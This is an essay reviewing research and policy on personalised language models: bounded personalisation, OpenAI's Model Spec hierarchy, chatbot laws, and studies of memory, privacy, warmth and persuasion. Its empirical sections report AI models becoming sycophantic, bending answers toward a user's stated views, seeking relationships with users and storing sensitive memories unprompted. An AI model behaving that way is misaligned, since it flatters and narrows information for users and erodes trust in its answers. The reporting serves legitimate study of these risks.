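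### Sorting behaviour by whom it affects

In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) offers a principle for the decisions that Kirk and colleagues left open. Gârbacea mainly argues against training on averaged preferences, which serves people with minority tastes badly, and cites Arrow's impossibility theorem in support. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that it does not formally apply to reward models, but draws the lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values.

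One objection is that fully personalised models would leave society with no shared standards by which to hold AI systems accountable. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviours into three groups:

- **Appropriate to personalise:** style, tone, length, format and level of expertise.
- **Needing safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations. Here users need to know how the system is adapting, and to be able to control and contest it.
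- **Universal:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information, and a ban on misinformation and on content that harms third parties.

The dividing line is largely whether a behaviour affects other people, which is close to Mill's harm principle. This line gives a company more guidance than the tiers do. For instance, the partisan radio host would fall in the middle group, so an app could offer that voice if it told users what it was doing and let them turn it off.

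The scheme is less clear about harm to the user. The paper's table puts only harm to third parties in the universal group, but the text adds content that could harm users. The addition is sensible, since few people think a user should be able to personalise a model into encouraging suicide. But a principle based on effects on others cannot justify it, and the paper offers no second principle for deciding when protecting users from their own choices becomes paternalism.

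Tone is a harder case. Gârbacea counts it as clearly appropriate to personalise, yet a warm, endlessly patient tone may keep a lonely person talking all night. The paper would require safeguards for vulnerable people, but applying them would mean more profiling to identify who is vulnerable.

Other proposals in the paper address the problem more directly. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and wants independent auditors to look for manipulation. Systems should also learn what users want from personalisation itself, since many people would rather not live in a filter bubble. These proposals limit how a system treats its user, but someone still has to decide what goes in the universal group. If no way of combining people's values is neutral, neither is that decision. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a right to challenge the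 result, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree.

### Limits in force by late 2026

The closest working parallel to the tiers is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October that year, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** rules that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions, which cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law.
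2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from companies that build on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing.

This ranking settles the conflict that the 2023 framework left open within Tier Two, because OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's. OpenAI also writes the top level, which is broader than Tier One because it includes lawful conduct that the company considers too dangerous. Guidelines, the lowest level, have no equivalent in the tiers because they are provider policies that rank below the user's wishes. In OpenAI's own consumer products, personalisation may never override anything above guidelines. OpenAI encourages outside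 developers to follow the same rule but does not require it. The similarity to the tiers is not evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI, which had announced customisation within limits before the preprint appeared.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new version also has several pages on how models should use memories and past conversations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, an article for the German trade site KIberblick, a model should not use personal context merely because it is available, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. If a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, an email it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it. If asked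 how it used such context, the model should answer fully and accurately.

Cornelißen reports that a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If past conversations suggest that a user is conservative but the user asks for a left-wing radio host, the request takes priority.

OpenAI also made a commitment relevant to dependency when it said, in a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. All of these are statements of intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it. An instruction about what a model may mention also does not limit how long the company keeps the data.

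Some legislators have also regulated more than content. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Tier One, as Kirk and colleagues defined it in 2023, consists only of restrictions on model providers, so it doesn't cover a legal requirement for chatbot operators to issue break reminders.

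Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans depend on what a system does to a person, so a provider could in principle break the law with a series of individually harmless messages.

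However, an adult who spends six hours a day with an affectionate chatbot has no right to California's break reminders, and the European bans apply only if the system manipulates that person or exploits a vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm. Otherwise, these laws let the company that runs the chatbot decide whether to limit its influence over that user.

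## Tests of the predicted benefits and risks since 2024

How strict the limits on personalisation should be depends partly on which predicted effects occur. The 2024 article relied heavily on analogies with older technologies. Researchers have since tested many of the article's predictions directly, and some of the most informative studies come from its authors.

### PRISM and its participants, two years on

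In April 2024, the month the article came out, its four authors and eight other researchers released a dataset for studying whose preferences models follow. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. Most then chatted with LLMs from a set of 21. Up to four models answered the opening message, the participant scored each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

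PRISM links every score to the profile of the person who gave it. A developer can use these links to train a reward model r(x, y, u), whose score for answer y to prompt x also depends on the user, u. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can score the same answer high for some users and low for others.

Researchers can also compare what people say they want with what they choose. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for picking an answer, though the design of the task may partly explain this.

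PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. Participants who had conversations with the models averaged 5.7 conversations and scored about 49 answers each. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered the dataset too small to model individuals effectively and used other datasets for their tests.

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found out how much a model could learn from it anyway. They brought back 530 participants after two years, and each of them chatted with four models without knowing which was which:

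- a standard Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt
- a Llama model fine-tuned on the pooled PRISM ratings
- a Llama model fine-tuned on the same ratings while learning a separate set of numbers to represent each user

Participants preferred the two fine-tuned models, but the individually tuned one was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings. This weakly supports usefulness and respect for values as benefits of personalisation. It supports democratisation more strongly, because most of the gain seems to have come from asking a more varied group of people. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, which may account for some of their appeal.

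Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both traits in their ratings. A company that trains on such ratings will tend to strengthen these traits, even unintentionally. The experiment measured preferences in short conversations, so it cannot show whether the traits harmed anyone.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. It ranked the four models in roughly the right order but predicted individual choices poorly. That matters because much of the research on personalised models relies on simulated users.

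### How much there is to gain

Dong's team compared eight methods of learning preferences on three datasets. One contains five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The other two are synthetic. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposing preferences about, for example, how much expertise an answer should assume. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models to represent eight people.

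The possible gain from personalisation depends on how much users disagree. If a developer settled every comparison in Personal-LLM by majority vote, the result would match one simulated user's choices 33% of the time, which is worse than chance, and another's 93% of the time. A perfect personalised model would match both users every time, so it could add at most 67 percentage points for the first and 7 for the second.

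For the five real annotators, majority voting matched between 81% and 87% of choices, which leaves at most 13 to 19 percentage points for improvement. The true limit is lower because real people, unlike the simulated users, do not always make the same choice twice.

On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, while on datasets with strong disagreement they differed by up to 36%. The most accurate method overall was a single reward model that learned shared and individual tastes together, which beat separate reward models for each person by up to 6%. But for the user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, a separate model worked best, the shared one only partly succeeded, and an ordinary reward model failed altogether. These findings support the prediction that personalisation would benefit respect for values and diversity, especially for people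 with minority tastes, although the users were simulated.

Dong and colleagues also found a drawback to personalisation, which they call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its results on safety and reasoning then fell by up to 20%. The large falls occurred only with the two synthetic datasets, and training on the Reddit summaries made little difference. A reward model only scores answers, so this is evidence of a worse training signal, but it does not show whether a chatbot trained on that signal would behave dangerously. The 2024 taxonomy does not list this kind of damage to a model's general abilities.

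These experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested much newer models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's needs and one that avoided them, and human annotators checked that both were otherwise good. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best at picking the answer that met the user's needs, with a top accuracy of 75.94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

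In the main test the models saw nothing about the user, so the 75.94% result mostly reflects general good judgement. Adding the user's past questions made the choices worse, unless another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. The benchmark therefore shows that using a profile well is difficult, but it does not directly test whether a model can predict a real person's choices.

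Zhang, Liu and August (2026) came closer to everyday use in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* by starting from real conversations. Five recent LLMs wrote answers using facts about the users that annotators had already judged relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of these answers no better than generic ones. The users themselves might have disagreed, but the result suggests that companies shouldn't assume personalisation is useful.

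### What ChatGPT remembered

The best evidence on privacy comes from ChatGPT users who exercised their right under EU law to a copy of their data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 people who had donated their records. By searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", they estimated that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked.

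Personal data, as EU law defines it, appeared in 28% of the memories, and data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, appeared in 7%. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information proactively. Psychological insights appeared in 52% of the memories. Most of these concerned wishes and goals, but one recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

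GPT-4o did the sorting, and its agreement with human annotators on the legal categories averaged 74%, so the 28% is approximate. The figures for psychological content are more reliable because agreement there was 93%.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. Their method suggests that this figure is the average overlap in wording between each memory and the user's history, including earlier memories. Separately, an LLM rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased. Some of the rest were guesses, such as a memory that a user liked Nirvana, which was based on their request for "bands like Nirvana".

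Accurate memory eases the taxonomy's concern about profiling, because the system is less likely to put someone in the wrong category. It does not ease the concern about privacy, since an accurate record of an illness reveals more than a mistaken one. The study measured what the system stored, not whether anyone was harmed by a leak or by how ChatGPT used the information. OpenAI has since changed the memory feature, so the shares may be different today.

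Other systems make more mistakes when they build a profile. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM extract lasting facts about users from real conversations, annotators found many of the facts doubtful. The most common error was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. The model also took a fictional cover letter as evidence that its user had five years of marketing experience.

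### Narrower and more agreeable answers

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues presented PRISK, a test of three ways a model can make bad use of accurate information about someone. They put questions to 13 LLMs under four conditions: no personal context, a user profile, extracts from past conversations, and both the profile and the extracts. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, education, health and preferences. The past conversations were synthetic and touched on the subject of the question without containing the answer.

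The test has about 3,000 cases. For the second measure below, the researchers combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles and checked which useful options each answer left out. The scores are averages across the 13 models, on a scale where 100 is best.

| What a high score means | No personal context | Profile and past conversations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer avoids needless references to the user | 100 | 54 | 45.9 points |
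| The answer includes the options useful to that user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 points |
| The answer does not bend towards the user's views | 87 | 25 | 61.7 points |

Scores on the first measure varied widely between models. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. This fault was also fairly easy to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose to 91 when the researchers told it to consider first whether it needed the personal information. The same instruction raised its score on narrowing only from 31 to 39.

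The profile caused most of the harm. When researchers in one experiment on sycophancy reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

These results are mainly evidence about bias reinforcement. They are also relevant to profiling, because the useful options that models left out varied with the user's gender, age and health. All of the measures are of model behaviour, and LLMs did most of the scoring, though human reviewers agreed with them 84% to 90% of the time. PRISK is also deliberately hard, because the researchers chose past conversations that were likely to make a model personalise. A real product might not supply a full profile with every question.

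The feedback loop that the taxonomy predicts takes longer to develop. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed too readily, and PRISM-X participants rewarded sycophancy, but neither study followed the same people through the whole loop.

### Attachment and dependency

Dependency also takes time to develop, and two studies have followed people for long enough to look for it. One is based on the theory in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, where Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a long relationship with an AI changes what a person wants. Alignment research has often treated people's preferences as fixed before they use a system. If preferences change with use, a system could satisfy its user perfectly because it had helped to shape what the user wants.

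"Socioaffective alignment" is their term for how a system should behave inside such a relationship. It raises conflicts within one person, such as between comfort now and wellbeing later, or between an AI companion and human friends. They expected personalisation to deepen these relationships because a system that remembers past conversations offers continuity, one that knows its user well is hard to replace, and tailored replies make each side's behaviour depend on the other's.

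*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK. In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other participants had a single conversation, for comparison. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. They also randomised whether it could draw on earlier chats.

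Warmer versions increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with colder versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. Yet people found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks went by, and their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the model more while liking it less.

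Memory had much less effect than warmth. People clearly noticed that the model remembered them, but this made no difference to how engaging they found it or to their emotional and social health. Memory moved them 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool, and 4.5 points towards feeling that AI seems conscious, compared with 14.5 and 11 points for warmth. These results modestly support the anthropomorphism entry, but offer little support for the idea that memory itself creates dependency. The trial also counts against the predicted benefit of empathy and companionship, at least as a route to better wellbeing within a month.

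The five-day Google DeepMind trial suggests the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to a long survey, or one with neither. The personalised versions did not make people feel closer to the AI, accept more of its impossible suggestions or regret sharing information.

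The exploratory results contained some hints of an effect. People whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they shared grew faster from day to day. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made, so chance may explain them.

Both trials measured effects on people, which makes them more relevant to harm than tests of model outputs. But they lasted days or weeks and recruited from the general population, so they can't rule out dependency in a lonely person who has confided in the same AI companion for two years.

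### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

The taxonomy's entry on malicious use includes manipulation by someone who knows a lot about the victim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments that tested how well LLMs could persuade 76,977 UK adults in conversation, each on one of 707 political issues. Some of the models were given personal information, such as the participant's initial view and reasons for it. In some versions, the researchers also used age, ideology and party to train the models.

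Personal information increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and by less than one point with each method the researchers used to supply it. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. On these figures, a propagandist would gain more from a better prompt than from personal information about each voter. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

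Results outside politics are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) covers two studies of charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to a different kind of reader did worst in both. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones and made people more willing to pay or donate.

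These experiments measured changes in what people believed or gave, which comes closer to measuring harm than scoring a model's behaviour does. None tested the most worrying case, a fraudster who knows about a person's specific debt, illness or failed exam, and age and party membership are a poor substitute for such knowledge.

They also do not test polarisation, because persuading someone of an assigned position can move that person's views closer to other people's or further away, depending on where everyone started.

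### Entries without a good test

Besides polarisation, these studies leave eight entries without a good test: efficiency, effort, user autonomy, inclusion and accessibility, access disparities, labour productivity, labour displacement and environmental harms. PRISM-X offers clues about user autonomy and environmental harms. Its participants viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them, which suggests that people value control but does not show that they gain any. Putting user descriptions in the prompt took 38 times as many tokens as fine-tuning when the models were answering questions, but nobody converted this into energy or compared it with the energy used in training.

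Most of the untested entries concern society as a whole, where randomised trials of individuals are of limited help. Researchers cannot learn what happens to wages or politics when almost everyone has a model with memory by giving one to some people and a model without memory to others.
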